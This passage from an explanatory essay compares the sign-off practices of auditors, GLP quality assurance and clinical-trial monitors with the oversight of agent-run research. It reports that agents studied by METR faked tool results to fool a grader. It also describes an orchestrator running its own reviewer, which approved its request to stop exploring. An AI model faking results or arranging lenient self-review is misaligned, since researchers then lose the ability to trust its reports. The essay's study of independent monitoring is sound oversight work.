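This test finds invoices that are wrong, but it can't find sales that the company never recorded, because they are not on the list. To look for those, auditors start from delivery records and check that each delivery led to an invoice. The 900 missing X-rays are the same kind of problem, because only someone who starts from the hospital's own list will notice them.

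Auditors also test the company's own controls. If the company requires two managers to approve every large payment, an auditor can select some payments and check for both approvals. If the control works, she can do less testing of her own. Suppose she wants at most a 5% chance of missing a material error if there is one. If the controls would catch half of such errors, her own tests can have a 10% chance of missing one, and the sample in the example falls from about 150 invoices to about 115. However well the controls work, she can't rely on them alone for important items.

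The partner who signs an audit opinion has seen only part of the audit team's work and concentrates on the difficult judgements. For listed companies, an experienced reviewer from outside the team also examines the most important of those judgements before the firm issues the report. If the evidence is inadequate, the partner can qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

An audit opinion offers reasonable assurance, which the standards define as high but not absolute. Managers who collude to forge documents can deceive a competent auditor.

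### Three signatures compared

| | Clinical trial | GLP study | Company accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the signature asserts | To the signer's knowledge, the report is an accurate account of the trial | The study director accepts responsibility for the data and states how far the study complied with GLP | The accounts are free of material error, with reasonable assurance |
| What someone examined | Consent, key data and a sample of other data | The protocol, selected phases of the work, and the report against the raw data | Samples of transactions, the company's controls, and major judgements |
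| Who examined it | Monitors from outside the site, sometimes also auditors | A quality assurance unit from outside the study | The audit team, from outside the company |
| What it leaves open | Whether the trial asked a useful question | Whether the design was good enough | Small errors and well-hidden fraud |

All three signers rely on checks they did not carry out themselves. This puts them closer to the hospital researcher's position than a radiologist, who reads a scan herself before signing for it. However, their fields depend on written rules, stable procedures, known kinds of error, and staff who can answer questions and face consequences. Agent-run research meets some of these conditions better than others.

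### Written rules and stable procedures

Monitors and inspectors compare the work with a protocol, and auditors compare the accounts with accounting standards. Agents can also follow a fixed plan. ADAMON suggests keeping that plan short, because detailed protocols produced many violations that may not have mattered. If the researcher's plan fixed every setting, the agents could depart from it hundreds of times, and she would have to find the 900 missing images among changes to file names and batch sizes.

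Stable procedures are harder to find in agent-run research. An auditor can test a few dozen payments and rely on the result if the company handled the rest in the same way. An agent can follow an instruction 50 times and then lose it when its context is next compacted. The supplier may also replace the model, and then evidence about the old one may no longer apply.

Ordinary software is much more consistent. Auditors usually test an automated control less than a manual one, because a program that blocks one unauthorised payment will block the next, as long as nobody changes the program. Similarly, if a program locks the test images and the agents can't alter that program, the researcher can try to open the images without permission and, if she fails, rely on the lock for all 580 steps. She can't test in the same way whether the agents will follow an instruction to leave the images alone.

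### Known errors, and how much they matter

ADAMON's auditors used a manual for each trial that defined which violations to count as major. A research group could write a similar manual for agents, using catalogues such as the 45 failure patterns that Fei and colleagues identified. But the group would know little about how often each error changes a conclusion, and a new model might make different mistakes. The violation rate in ADAMON was several times what its planners had expected, even though their field had far more experience with its errors.

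Central statistical monitoring needs many sites doing the same work. A single agent-run project has nothing to compare with, but the researcher could have several agents prepare the same data separately. If four of them each load 4,000 images and the fifth loads 3,100, she knows to check why. But if all five drop the unlabelled images, the comparison won't reveal it.

Research errors also can't be added up in a common unit like the euro. For some claims, she could still work out how large an error would have to be to matter. In the pneumonia paper, the adapted model detected 420 cases and the original detected 390. Leaving out 900 images could have reversed that order, but leaving out fewer than 30 could not, even if all of them showed pneumonia that only the original model could detect.

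That threshold applies only to the ranking of the two models on detected cases. The false alarm rate would need its own threshold, and a bug in the scoring program can't be expressed as a number of images. She would have to fix such a bug and rerun the test to find out whether it is material.

### Questions, consequences and independence

Under E6(R3), a sponsor that discovers a serious violation at a site should find the root cause, correct it and confirm that the correction worked. If significant problems persist, the sponsor should consider ending the site's participation. Site staff can explain what they did, and they could lose their jobs and licences.

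The researcher can ask an agent why it dropped the images, but the model generates a new answer and may no longer have the relevant part of its history. She should treat the answer as a lead to check against the transcript. Agents are easier to correct in one respect, because she can change an instruction once for all later runs, whereas a sponsor may have to retrain staff at a hundred hospitals.

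Deterrence is a bigger gap. Auditors have a company's managers sign statements that they have disclosed everything relevant, and a manager who lies in one risks prosecution. An agent faces no such risk when it states that it reported every run. Expecting a check can even make agents less honest, as when the agents that METR studied faked tool results to see whether they could fool a grader. Only the researcher and whoever else set up the project can face consequences, so the results of the checks need to go directly to them.

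How far a check can be trusted depends on who controls the checker. In the CRUX projects, the orchestrator ran its own reviewer, and in one of them a sub-agent approved the orchestrator's first request to stop exploring. In a laboratory, the equivalent would be a study director who hires the inspector and decides when to call him in. The researcher can fix this fairly easily by starting the reviewing agent herself, using another company's model, giving it direct access to the files and having it report to her. She would still need to test it, as she would any monitor.

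### What the rules leave out

Agents that prepare data in a standard way and run one planned test could meet most of these conditions, but exploratory research meets few of them. It has no fixed protocol, because its purpose is to find out what to test, and its methods change from day to day. Nobody can say how large an error would have to be to be material until there is a claim it could affect.

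The professions don't solve this problem either. The US GLP rule excludes basic exploratory studies of whether a substance has any potential use, and E6(R3) is mainly for trials that companies intend to submit to regulators. A chemist can try a hundred compounds and pursue the one that looks best without a quality assurance inspector watching, because that compound still has to pass toxicity studies and clinical trials before a company can sell it. A paper by agents may have no such later stage, so the exploratory result may be what readers act on.
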